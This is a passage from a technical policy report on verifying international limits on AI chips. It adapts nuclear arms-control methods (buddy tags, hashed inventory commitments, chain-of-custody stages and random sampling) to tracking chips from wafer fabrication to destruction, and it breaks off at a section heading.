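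The reviewers also stressed control of the perimeter during the notice period. The motion sensor reveals tags coming in, but not surplus warheads going out. For missiles, Jordan suggested taking a satellite image just before announcing the inspection and comparing it with what the inspectors find. That would be harder for warheads, which are small enough to leave in an ordinary truck. DeLand and colleagues reply that every tagging scheme needs perimeter monitoring, and that designing it was outside their project. This is a fair defense of the buddy tag against other tags, but surplus warheads could still leave undetected. One reviewer proposed locking down individual storage bunkers instead of the whole site, which would at least shorten the boundary.

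Finally, critics asked what buddy tags add to a plain declaration. The team answered that a tag provides independent evidence that an item belongs to the permitted stock, and that tags can work even if the host never declares where its items are. The second benefit seems more important, because if a state declares how many warheads each site currently holds, any surplus that inspectors find at a site chosen without warning already contradicts the declaration. Buddy tags are most useful when the host refuses to provide these counts.

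### One tag per chip, rack or container

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use buddy tags for AI chips, so any comparison has to be inferred from the warhead work. The table assumes a stock of a million chips and Princeton's price of $200 per tag. A tag with a secure enclosure would cost more.

| One tag for each | Tags needed | Cost of tags | What inspectors count | What the count can miss |
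|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1,000,000 | $200 million | Individual packages or modules | Dead or fake chips |
| Rack of 72 processors | About 13,900 | $2.8 million | Racks | Modules removed from a rack |
| Sealed case of 32 chips | 31,250 | $6.3 million | Cases | Contents that were wrong before sealing |

A tag for each chip would cost less than 1 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip, but inspectors would have to open every server to see the chips they were counting. A working chip already has a device key that identifies it, which is better than a buddy tag. If a registry lists every permitted key, a chip whose key isn't on the list counts as an untagged item. So although buddy tags mostly don't suit chips, Fetter and Garwin's idea of banning untagged items carries over well.

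Racks are easier to count than chips, but a half-empty rack looks much like a full one from across the room. Inspectors would have to seal the racks or query the chips, and either step makes the buddy tag largely redundant. Sealed cases in a warehouse are the closest match to warheads in storage, but each seal already has a unique identifier, so a buddy tag helps only if the host won't let inspectors near the cases.

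The remaining use is at a sensitive site, such as a military data center, where the host might let inspectors look at racks through a window but not connect to anything. The inspectors would then have to accept that the racks might contain no working chips.

### The notice period at a data center

A host expecting inspectors would want to bring in registered chips to replace any it had diverted, and to remove chips it never registered. Inspectors could make the replacement much harder, without motion sensors, by querying every registered chip at the site as soon as they announced the visit and timing the replies.

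Unregistered chips won't respond to such a call, so only controlling the exits can stop the host from removing them. Exits are harder to control for chips than for warheads, because a single van could carry a hundred modules. But a large stock would be more difficult to remove in time, since the 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 H100s weigh more than 125 tons.

Locking down single data halls, like the reviewer's bunkers, would shorten the perimeter that guards and cameras have to watch. The data center could keep serving customers, since only the hardware has to stay in place, but repairs would have to wait. An electricity meter could also help, since switching off 1,000 chips at roughly one kilowatt each would cut a 10-megawatt site's load by a tenth, unless the host ran other equipment to make up the difference.

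Buddy tags also hide movements between sites, which suits nuclear states but not export regulators. A cloud company may want to keep competitors from learning how many chips of each type it has at a site, but confidentiality rules for inspectors might be enough. Under a treaty, a state with military clusters would have a stronger reason for secrecy, because an adversary could use a map of its chips to choose targets for sabotage.

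### Committing to a hidden inventory

A state could keep its list of holdings secret and still let inspectors check it. Fetter and Garwin imagined depositing the list with a neutral judge who would answer only yes or no to questions such as "Is tank number 1197 allowed in zone 11?" They noted that cryptography could replace the judge.

The modern method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short code. Calculating the code is easy, but recovering the data from it or finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. Publishing the code therefore commits the host to a list without revealing the list.

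Suppose a treaty allows a company four chips. The company lists them as follows.

| Place | Secret entry | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip 0417, Oslo | A |
| 2 | Chip 0562, Madrid | B |
| 3 | Chip 0733, Oslo | C |
| 4 | Chip 0908, Madrid | D |

1. The company adds a long random number to each entry and hashes the result, which gives codes A to D. Without the random numbers, an inspector could hash guesses such as "Chip 0417, Oslo" and see which matched.
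2. The company hashes A and B together to get E, and C and D together to get F. It then hashes E and F together to get R, and sends the inspector only R.
3. The next day, the inspector announces a visit to Oslo, picks a chip there and reads its key, which identifies it as chip 0733.
4. The company reveals the third entry, its random number, and codes D and E. The inspector hashes the entry to get C, hashes C with D to get F, and hashes E with F. If the result is R, the company had listed chip 0733 at Oslo before it knew about the visit.

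The inspector learns nothing about the other three chips. If the inspector finds a fifth chip in Oslo, the company has no entry to open for it, and the inspector has found an untagged item. The inspector can also pick an entry at random, ask the company to open it, and check whether the chip is at the listed location. The method scales well because proving one entry takes two codes in a list of four and only 20 in a list of a million.

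R does the same job as the buddy tag's motion sensor. After the announcement, the host can't change which chips it has assigned to Oslo, just as it couldn't bring in extra tags. It can still carry unlisted chips out, so the exits need the same control as before. The company would also have to send a new R regularly, perhaps every day, to keep up with its own shipments and repairs.

### The warhead data-exchange trials

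Researchers at a nonproliferation center in California have built a more elaborate version for warheads. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) describes how they showed it to 25 officials and experts in December 2022, using 50 made-up warhead "passports", half American and half Russian. A passport records each movement and maintenance operation, with its time, place and personnel. The host sends the other side a code for each passport and updates it as the warhead's status changes. Later, the other side issues a "data challenge", asking the host to reveal selected details and prove that they match the code. The challenger can make good use of old intelligence here, because the host doesn't know what the challenger has already seen.

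*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) sets out the full design. Each event in a warhead's life gets its own small tree of codes, so the host can reveal the warhead's location without revealing its components. Each record also includes the code of the previous one, so the host can't change past records without being detected. Because neither government trusts the other's hash function, the system runs an American one and a Russian one and joins the results.

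The host also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the hidden record obeys the treaty's rules. A rule might require a certain rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train, the host has to flag and explain the exception.

In Perry and Zhukov's tests, each record took about 37 minutes to prove and less than 25 milliseconds to check. The receiving side would have to store about 22 gigabytes for 10,000 updates a day over 30 years. If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips generated one update a year, producing the proofs would take about 1,400 of the test machines running continuously. The industry could afford that, and Perry and Zhukov suggest that a hash function designed for such proofs would reduce the work considerably.

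The design would need to change before it could enforce a cap. Perry and Zhukov hide even the number of warheads until challenges begin to link the records, whereas the team at the 2022 demonstration said the initial exchange would reveal the total. For chips, the host could submit a list with exactly as many places as the treaty allows, with blank entries in the unused places. This would keep the actual number secret and still prevent the host from listing more than the cap.

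The codes prove that the host hasn't changed its records, but not that the records were true. The 2022 team acknowledged that its system covered only declared warheads and would still need inspections, though perhaps fewer. When asked whether a state could swap a warhead for another object, the team replied that the Russian military tracks even training warheads and doesn't open containers during transport or storage. That answer relies on the host's own custody practices. An inspector could instead check the device key of a working chip.

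## What would the chain look like from chip factory to disposal?

Every check described so far compares a chip with a record, which someone has to create at the factory and keep accurate until the owner scraps the chip. Nearly all published plans for chip custody therefore start with a chip registry, but they differ on who reports to it and how an outsider would detect a false entry.

### The published proposals

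The simplest version of the chain would need few participants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a registry of chip owners and locations is feasible within a year, and notes that fewer than 20 plants make new cutting-edge AI chips.

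Reports from those six companies would cover where most chips start and where many end up, but not the trade in between. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that customers buy from Nvidia directly, from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. The resellers are small, numerous and spread around the world. A registry that leaves them out would not track chips through the part of the trade that is hardest to monitor.

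Al Ramiah and colleagues want a fuller registry. The manufacturer would give each chip a cryptographic identifier, and a central database would log its owners, its declared use and every transfer. Software would look for anomalies, such as a chip that reports from a different region than its registered laboratory. Customs officers would seize chips that the database doesn't list, and certified auditors would visit large data centers. Chipmakers would also log each batch of wafers, the silicon discs that plants cut into dies, so regulators could compare the log with factory output and shipping records.

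The cheapest way to test such records is to pick exported chips at random and trace each through its contracts, shipping papers and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents, and they expect it to work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication. They rate the effectiveness of on-site inspections as high.

Baker relies much more on inspections. The appendix to his 2023 study describes a hypothetical treaty that would require states to declare the location, specifications and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and of every machine that makes them. Data-center chips would be allowed only in declared factories, data centers, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. To catch a factory under-reporting its output, inspectors would put instruments on the chip-making machines,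 monitor purchases of materials and watch the exits. To catch a state diverting declared chips, they would pick random identifiers from the register and ask to see those chips.

Baker wanted the appendix to show that inspectors could verify chip accounts mostly with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, and he says it is not a policy suggestion. He counts at least five layers of defense against a state that hides chips and three against one that tampers with them. Several of these layers depend on the same inspectors comparing chips with the same register, so a state that corrupted the register would weaken those layers all at once. He thinks the best layers could have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation, but no exercise has tested that estimate.

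*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most demanding proposal. States would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would announce each transfer at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Monitoring would begin when the processors and their memory are fabricated and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

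The draft would also allow limits on yearly chip production. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about fitting AI chips with secure processors that can enforce rules, acknowledges that a cap on total data-center computing power would not need such processors, because effective supply-chain tracking would be enough.

These proposals barely cover handovers, which is where custody failed in the NuDiVe exercise. Baker lists his measures by type of site, and the draft agreement leaves its monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. The boundary-based approach can fill in some of the missing steps. It sorts an item's movements into static, transit and dynamic processes and assigns a boundary to each. The chain below is inferred from that warhead method, and no laboratory appears to have designed or tested one for chips. The chain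 assumes a treaty between states that distrust each other's manufacturers. A regulator enforcing export controls can usually trust the chipmakers and start tracking later.

### Wafers and testing

Blank wafers enter the fabrication plant, machines build circuits on them over many weeks, and finished wafers leave. If inspectors can count the wafers entering and leaving, they don't have to watch the work, which would expose trade secrets. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and has room for about 60 dies of the H100's size, so the number of finished wafers sets an upper limit on the number of chips.

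The chip factory's outer wall is the boundary, and Baker's instruments and exit checks are the chain-of-custody measures. The draft agreement cites a precedent from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could visit certain former missile plants and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

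Size helps inspectors much less with silicon, because a bare die weighs only about 1.5 grams. A standard carrier box holds 25 wafers, or about 1,500 dies, which would be worth $45 million as finished chips at $30,000 each. But a bare die is useless until an advanced packaging plant joins it to memory, and there are few such plants. Inspectors at the wafer plant could therefore concentrate on whole carriers and leave the plant's own security staff to prevent the theft of single dies. The inspectors would seal each carrier before it left for packaging, which may happen in another country.

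Before the wafers leave, the plant tests every die with fine probes and maps which ones work. The registry would record each wafer's identification number, its number of die positions and this map. The main gap is that only the plant would know whether the map is accurate. The share of dies that pass, called the yield, is one of a chipmaker's most closely guarded figures, so inspectors would have no outside figure to check the map against.

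### Packaging, where a chip gets its identity

The packaging plant cuts up the wafers, joins the good dies to stacks of memory and tests the results. This stage turns a chip from a numbered position on a wafer into a device that can sign a message and carry a tag. Packaging is also dynamic. Its boundary would be the doors of the AI packaging line. If the same building packages phone chips, the line would need its own walls and exits, much like the "plant within a plant" that the weapons laboratories studied.

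The best time to register a chip is when the plant powers up the finished package on a test machine. The inspectors' own equipment would read the chip's public key, and a technician would add a particle tag and photograph the tag. The registry entry would link the key and the tag to the die's original position on the wafer.

A chip on a test machine can run a known program at full speed, which shows that it is a working processor with roughly the declared performance. Inspectors can therefore be much surer of what they are tracking than in the exercise in Norway, where they had no way to authenticate the bomb.

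Registration doesn't help inspectors find chips that a plant never registers. A plant that wants to hide good chips would report them as waste, so inspectors have to account for the waste too. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers with 60 die positions each. The wafer tests reject 18,000 dies, and 2,000 of the remaining 42,000 fail after packaging. Each package uses six stacks of memory. The table compares an honest declaration with two ways of hiding 1,000 good chips.

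| | Honest | 1,000 chips hidden as rejected dies | 1,000 chips hidden as failed packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected dies declared | 18,000 | 19,000 | 18,000 |
| Failed packages declared | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Chips registered | 40,000 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Memory stacks accounted for, of 252,000 delivered | 252,000 | 246,000 | 252,000 |
| What the plant can't produce | Nothing | 1,000 rejected dies and 6,000 memory stacks | 1,000 failed packages |

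All three declarations add up to 60,000, so checking the arithmetic would catch nothing. Inspectors need to see the scrap itself. Plants normally saw a wafer into dies on a sheet of adhesive film, and a machine then lifts off the good dies and leaves the rejects in place. Inspectors could photograph the film afterwards and check that the gaps match the good positions on the wafer map. A plant that took a good die and reported it as a reject would leave a gap in the wrong place, unless it put a dummy there.

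Failed packages need to be counted, tagged and registered like any other chip, and inspectors would pick some at random and try to run them. The plant would then destroy the scrap from each batch under observation, so that it couldn't build up a stock of old rejects to present again later.

The plant and the inspectors would also have to agree on what counts as a failed die. Manufacturers routinely sell processors with a few faulty blocks switched off, so a die that fails the test for a company's best chip may still work as a cheaper one, and a state could use it in a secret cluster. Inspectors should therefore treat a die as scrap only once the plant has physically destroyed it, whatever its test result.

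Memory shipments provide a second record for checking chip counts. The memory comes from a few other companies, mostly in other countries, so a packaging plant that hid chips by declaring them rejected dies would also have to explain the missing memory stacks. This check doesn't catch chips falsely declared as failed packages, because that declaration also accounts for their memory. It is also much less useful in a country that makes both the processors and the memory. According to the draft agreement, China already has an emerging domestic supply chain for AI chips.

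A plant may object that these counts would reveal its yield. Inspectors could enter the counts into a jointly built device that shows only whether they add up, as the red and green lights did for warhead measurements, but both sides would have to trust the device. Strict confidentiality rules might be easier, because a leaked yield figure would hurt the plant commercially but would not help anyone build a bomb.

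### Servers, freight and warehouses

Technicians next mount the packages on modules and install the modules in servers, which is another dynamic process. The boundary is the secure store and assembly line, and the main measure is to query every key when the finished server first starts up. The registry would then link the chips to module and server numbers. The weak point is modules that don't end up in a server, because assemblers keep spares, break some during assembly and hold others back for testing. These should stay on the assembler's account as working chips until someone confirms where they went.

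Freight is a transit process, and the boundary is a sealed case like the one described for a pallet of servers. Baker would limit the time chips can spend between declared sites, so a shipment with no arrival entry in the registry by the agreed date would automatically raise an alarm. He would also have cameras monitor the cargo throughout the trip. That may be practical for a truck with a fixed camera, but seems harder for a case that changes planes twice. The deadline would reveal a theft only once it had passed, when the thief could already have the servers running.

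A warehouse is a static process, with the building or the individual cases as its boundary. If inspectors arrive unannounced and ask for a particular chip, the operator could claim that it shipped out that morning. Baker proposes requiring chips to stay at a site for a minimum time, so that inspectors could always reach some of the chips on the latest list before anyone could legitimately move them.

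The holding period need not cost much. The draft agreement's 14-day notice before each transfer could run while the chips sat in the warehouse. The 32 chips on a pallet are worth $960,000, so at 10 percent interest a two-week wait would cost about $3,700, or 0.4 percent of their value. For buyers who need computing power quickly, the delay would probably matter more than the interest.

### Installation and repair

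Installation is a short dynamic process followed by a long static one. Staff open the case in a declared data hall, start the servers and query every key. The registry records the hall and rack. While the servers run, the boundary is the hall or a sealed rack. Inspectors would return to query chips chosen from the registry and to look for chips that aren't on it.

Checking labels isn't enough on these visits. Avellar and Grunewald recount that US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had shown inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers. Inspectors could ask each chip to sign a random number, which a fake without a processor can't do.

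Current American records would be a poor basis for this stage. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it has now, and the general record-keeping rules don't require buyers to keep inventory logs. Only operators in a special program for approved data centers must keep such logs and report twice a year. Even the draft agreement's register could be almost 90 days out of date. The agreement's advance notices would show lawful moves between updates, but a secret move would go undetected until an inspector visited or the chip failed to answer a query.

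Repairs then repeatedly interrupt the static period. If 5 percent of the modules at a 10,000-chip site failed each year, the site would have 500 failures, or about ten a week. For each one, a technician removes the failed module and usually installs a different chip in its place. The failed module goes back to the server builder or to Nvidia, where a depot may fix it, strip it or scrap it.

The registry should record the removal of the old key and the addition of the new one together, with the time and reason, so that inspectors can match them with the log of a sealed rack. Operators could avoid the 14-day wait by keeping registered spares on site, since only the failed module would then need approval to leave.

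The main gap is chips that no longer power up, since an operator could report a working chip as failed, keep it, and send in a broken one instead. A returned chip would therefore still count as working at the site that reported the failure until depot staff had removed its cooling hardware and compared its particle tag with the factory image. Inspectors could also compare failure rates between sites. If a site returned twice as many dead chips as others with the same model, the cause might just be poor cooling, but it would make sense to visit that site next.

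### Resale and missing chips

Chips don't always move when they are resold. If a cloud company sells a running data center, the racks stay in place and physical custody continues as before. The registry records the new owner, who has to accept the old one's duties. If the chips do move, they go through the freight and warehouse stages again, usually without their original protective packaging.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would log each new owner and declared use. The draft agreement would normally approve sales between participating states and refuse sales to others. Under current US rules, according to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are still subject to US export law, but tracing chips through their records may be impractical without help from their governments.

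Small sales are a bigger problem under a treaty. The draft agreement doesn't require states to move clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer into declared sites. It forbids owners from splitting up a cluster to evade the rules, but a reseller with 1,000 old H100s could sell them to 63 unrelated buyers without any buyer exceeding the threshold. An agent could then buy the chips back one lot at a time. Under the draft, states are to make "reasonable efforts" to notice this, but its drafters chose not to require registration of every loose chip. A registry that followed chips individually would close the gap, but it would also mean monitoring many small owners who pose no danger.

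For scattered owners, random recalls may be the most promising idea. Avellar and Grunewald rate short-notice requests for end users to return a chip as highly effective, although no export regulator uses them yet. The user would mail in a module, and inspectors could read its tag and query its key in their own laboratory instead of visiting each owner. A user who had sold the chip to a smuggler would have to get it back in time. If a user had sold 50 out of 1,000 chips, a single request would have only a 5 percent chance of landing on a missing one, but 20 requests would catch that user about two times in three.

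The registry also needs a rule for chips that owners report as lost. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state could let chips "go missing", send them to a secret data center and plausibly deny any involvement. That denial is plausible only if chips go missing fairly often for ordinary reasons, so reducing ordinary losses would make deliberate ones stand out. The registry could keep every lost chip on the last owner's account, where it would use up part of the owner's quota. This would penalize honest owners after a real theft, but it would also give them a strong reason to secure their chips.

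### Elimination

Disposal is the closest parallel to dismantling a warhead. The host declares that an accountable item no longer exists and wants it removed from the count. The draft agreement treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, and it forbids states to destroy chips without oversight. Unsupervised destruction would also reduce computing power, but the registry could not show whether a missing chip had been destroyed or hidden.

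Chips are easier to deal with than warheads at this stage, because inspectors can watch. An AI chip is a product that anyone with enough money has been able to take apart for years, and watching someone crush it gives away nothing. The chip is also out of use, so removing its cooling to read a particle tag disrupts nothing. An observed destruction could go as follows:

1. The host brings the chips to a declared disposal site in a sealed case, and the inspector checks the seal and the list of identifiers.
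2. The inspector queries the chips that still run and reads the particle tags on those that don't.
3. An operator drills through the middle of each die while the inspector watches.
4. The inspector counts and photographs the drilled packages and signs a certificate, and the registry closes their entries.

Unlike shredding, drilling leaves the package recognizable, so an inspector can still count it and match its tag. At 30 seconds per chip, one operator could drill 10,000 in about 83 hours. The registry should keep the public keys of destroyed chips permanently. If a response to a query ever verified against one of those keys, it would show that someone had extracted the private key or that the chip had survived.

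A host might keep the real chip and hand over a decoy with a forged label to be destroyed. Nobody can examine the decoy properly once it has been drilled through, so inspectors should make their most careful checks just before destruction. They might cut open a few randomly chosen packages to confirm that each contains a die of the right size and design.

To avoid the need to watch chips being destroyed, Baker also suggests requiring states to store retired chips for a set period, after which the chips would be unusable or obsolete and hardly worth stealing. Because stored chips stay in place, inspectors could rely on sealed doors and cameras, and nobody would have to decide how much damage counts as destruction.

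Storage suits export controls better than a treaty on dangerous AI. A smuggler's customer wants chips that can compete with the latest models, and a five-year-old chip may not be worth the electricity it uses. A state building a secret cluster cares less about its power bill. The draft agreement cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, 1,000 chips taken out of storage after three years could do work that would have needed 27,000 when they went in. The draft would restrict research partly to stop this trend, so the danger would be smaller if those restrictions held. But any state that left the agreement could also use stored chips immediately, unlike drilled ones.

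Salvage is also a problem because nobody can practically separate the memory from the processor. Dealers in salvaged parts would mostly trade whole packages, which a repair shop could mount on working circuit boards. The draft bars anyone from salvaging or reselling components from retired AI hardware unless the technical body authorizes it. A reasonable policy would be to remove and destroy the package first, then release the server's ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling equipment. Module boards need more thought, because a hidden package can't be used without one.

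Commercial practice is far from this. Data-center operators typically hand old servers to disposal companies, which wipe or shred the storage drives, certify that the customers' data are gone, and resell or recycle the rest. Protecting data gives operators little reason to destroy an AI chip, because its main memory goes blank when the power is off. They can also sell a retired chip that still works, or sell a broken one for parts. A treaty would have to make disposal companies account for processors as well as data. It could start by requiring their certificates to list each chip's identifier and record whether the chip was resold, dismantled or destroyed.

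The table sets out the whole chain as inferred from the warhead method.

| Stage | Process | Boundary | Main measures | Registry record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer and test | Dynamic | Plant walls and exits | Instruments on machines, purchase records, exit checks | Wafer number, die positions, test map | False test results |
| Packaging with memory | Dynamic | Packaging line and its doors | Key query, particle tag, scrap count, memory count | Key, tag image, wafer position | Good chips declared as scrap |
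| Module and server assembly | Dynamic | Secure store and assembly line | Key query at first start-up | Chips linked to module and server | Spares and breakages |
| Freight | Transit | Sealed case | Seals, tracker, arrival deadline | Route, seal numbers, departure and arrival | Theft of the whole case |
| Warehouse | Static | Building or sealed cases | Cameras, random opening, minimum holding time | Arrival date, location in store | Small resellers outside the system |
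| Installation and use | Dynamic, then static | Data hall or sealed rack | Key queries, visits, seals | Hall, rack, date | Secret moves between checks |
| Repair and return | Dynamic, then transit | Rack, then sealed case, then depot | Rack log, tag check on dead chips | Old key out, new key in, reason | Working chips reported as dead |
| Resale | Static if the chips stay, transit if they move | As for use or freight | Transfer approval, random recall | New owner and declared use | Sales in small lots |
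| Elimination | Dynamic | Disposal room | Identity check, watched drilling | Certificate, key marked as destroyed | Decoys destroyed in place of chips |

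## How many chips would inspectors have to check, and at what cost?

Inspectors can verify a registry only by comparing it with the actual chips. The world has about 20 million AI chips, far too many to check one by one, so inspectors would pick registry entries at random and ask to see those chips. An owner who has secretly sold some of its chips can't know which entries inspectors will pick.

### Sampling a declared inventory

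Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the list is missing. Each randomly chosen entry has a probability of 1 − f of being in order, so n checks all come out clean with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, inspectors who check 100 will find a gap 63 percent of the time, and those who check 299 will find one 95 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent are missing, 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the fraction missing for 95 percent confidence, or 2.3 divided by that fraction for 90 percent.

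The formula does not depend on the size of the stock. Inspectors need 299 checks to detect that 1 percent of the chips are missing, whether the stock is 100,000 chips or 10 million, because each draw has the same 1-in-100 chance of landing on a missing chip. In a small stock, they need fewer checks if they never draw the same chip twice. At a site with 1,000 chips, 258 checks are enough to detect that ten are missing.

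The size of the stock matters again if a treaty aims to detect a given number of missing chips instead of a share, because 1,000 chips are a smaller fraction of a bigger stock. Detecting that 1,000 chips are missing with 95 percent confidence takes 299 checks in a stock of 100,000, but about 30,000 in a stock of 10 million. This could be awkward in a treaty between countries with unequal stocks. Chinese companies held roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to chipbriefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter drawing on the New York Times. If those were all H100s, inspectors would need about 3,500 checks to detect 1,000 missing. A country with ten times as many chips would have to accept about ten times as many checks to give the same assurance.

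If inspectors search places instead of checking items against a list, their workload doesn't have to grow with the number of legal items. Fetter and Garwin imagine 100 untagged missiles hidden in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 percent of the area and has a 20 percent chance of spotting each missile there. Four inspections a year would have an 80 percent chance of finding a violation within two years, no matter how many legal missiles the area held. The same reasoning applies to unregistered chips in a declared data hall, but not to chips in buildings that inspectors don't know about.

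A sample drawn from every owner's chips also provides little information about any one owner. For 95 percent confidence of finding a 1 percent gap at a company, inspectors would need to check 299 chips there, or 149,500 across 500 companies. Concentrated ownership could reduce that number. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for about half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, and checking 299 chips at each would total 1,495.

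### When the gaps are all in one place

The formula assumes that inspectors can sample any chip on the list. In practice they travel to a building and check many chips there, and a cheating owner can exploit this by emptying a single site. If an owner has 20 sites of equal size and has sold every chip at one of them, inspectors who visit five sites at random have a 25 percent chance of choosing the empty one. Checking more chips at the other sites doesn't improve that chance. Inspectors would have about a 68 percent chance of finding the empty site in four independent rounds, and would need eleven rounds to pass 95 percent.

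Drawing chips from the whole list would work much better, because with 5 percent of the stock missing, 59 checks would be enough. But those checks would be spread over about 19 of the 20 sites, so inspectors could not easily reduce both checks and travel.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large AI training runs, suggests that instead of hosting inspectors, owners could remove the storage drives from selected servers and send the servers to a neutral inspection site. Shavit expects this to appeal to owners who don't want inspectors in their data centers. Inspectors could also query every registered chip remotely before deciding where to go, since they would get no response from an emptied site.

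### Notice and holding periods

Sampling works only if the owner can't replace missing chips after learning where inspectors will look. If inspectors name a site a week ahead, the owner can move in chips from the other 19 sites, and inspectors will find a complete stock on every visit. Inspectors should therefore name the site late and choose the individual chips only after they arrive.

Nuclear inspectors have gradually won the right to give less notice. Baker reports that the IAEA's usual agreements required 24 hours, while states that accepted its stricter additional agreement allow some inspections on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. A truck averaging 80 kilometers an hour can cover about 1,900 kilometers in 24 hours but only 160 in two. Even with two hours' notice, an owner could move chips between neighboring buildings, so inspectors should treat a cluster of nearby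 sites as one and lock them all down at the same time.

Minimum holding periods make it easier to inspect chips that move often. If inspectors visit a warehouse at random times, once every four weeks on average, a pallet that stays for one day has a 3.5 percent chance of being there during a visit. Requiring it to stay for 14 days raises the chance to 39 percent.

### False alarms

Genuine chips sometimes fail to respond. At the repair rate assumed earlier, 5 percent of a site's chips fail each year. If the operator takes a week to log and replace each one, about 0.1 percent will be dead on any given day. A sample of 299 chips from a compliant site then has a 26 percent chance of including at least one dead chip. In a sample of 3,000, the chance is about 95 percent. So looking for a 0.1 percent gap is pointless if inspectors treat every unresponsive chip as a violation.

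Inspectors could ignore a single failure and raise the alarm only at two or more. For a sample of 299, this cuts the chance of wrongly accusing an honest operator from 26 to about 4 percent, but it also cuts the chance of detecting that 1 percent of the chips are missing from about 95 to 80 percent. Following up each failure would be better. The operator would have to produce the chip that did not respond within hours, and inspectors would compare its particle tag with the factory image. Only an operator who still had the chip could pass this check.

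Fetter and Garwin also warn that a host might deliberately raise the false-alarm rate before starting to cheat. An operator who let dead chips pile up to 1 percent of the stock would produce an average of about three failures per sample of 299. If the operator then sold another 1 percent, the average would rise to six, which inspectors might mistake for a bad batch of chips. Inspectors should therefore investigate a rising failure rate even when the operator can account for every chip.

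### What seals save

Seals mainly shorten each check rather than reduce the number of checks. If a thief has emptied 32 of the 3,125 sealed cases in a warehouse of 100,000 chips, or about 1 percent, inspectors need to check nearly 300 cases whether they test the chips or the seals. At half an hour to open a case, start the servers, query the keys and repack, the job takes 150 hours. At three minutes per seal, it takes 15 hours. A thief who instead took one chip from each of 1,000 cases would have to open almost a third of all the cases, and checking eight seals would probably reveal the theft.

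Skilled attackers can defeat seals, so inspectors should assume that some checks will miss a theft. If a check detects an opened case only half the time, inspectors would need about 600 checks instead of 300, the same number as if half as many cases had been opened.

Electronic seals on data center racks could make sampling unnecessary, because inspectors would query only the racks that someone had opened. The same 100,000 chips would fill about 1,390 racks of 72 chips each, and 44 readings of linked seals would cover all the racks.

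### Shavit's sampling plan

Shavit uses the same mathematics to catch owners who use declared chips for a forbidden training run, which is harder to detect than a missing chip. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for snapshots from such a run. They would also check each sampled chip's serial number to confirm that the owner hadn't resold it, and look for signs of tampering.

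For a run that lasts as long as the interval between inspections, his formula reduces to:

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q(1 − e^(−rt)))

Here s is the number of chips to sample, p is the desired chance of detection, q is the share of the owner's chips used in the run, r is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and t is the number of days between inspections. The term in the inner brackets is the chance that a chip used in the run has saved a snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, that chance is 95 percent.

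Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s uses about 10^25 operations to train a model in a month. The run needs roughly 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the stock, so inspectors have to examine about 63 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of catching it.

| Operations in the training run | Chips checked a year, stock of 100,000 | Chips checked a year, stock of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
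| 2.6 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 10^25 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Training more slowly on fewer chips does little to help an owner avoid detection. Each sample is less likely to include a chip used in the run, but the run lasts through more samples, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 percent. Owners who each contribute a few chips to a shared run are a bigger problem. Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as if they had one owner. This takes many more checks and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

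To detect a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. His plan requires chips that can log their activity securely, and he notes that many of the hundreds of thousands already sold could not. Checking only that chips are present doesn't require secure logging.

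### Baker's estimate, with newer numbers

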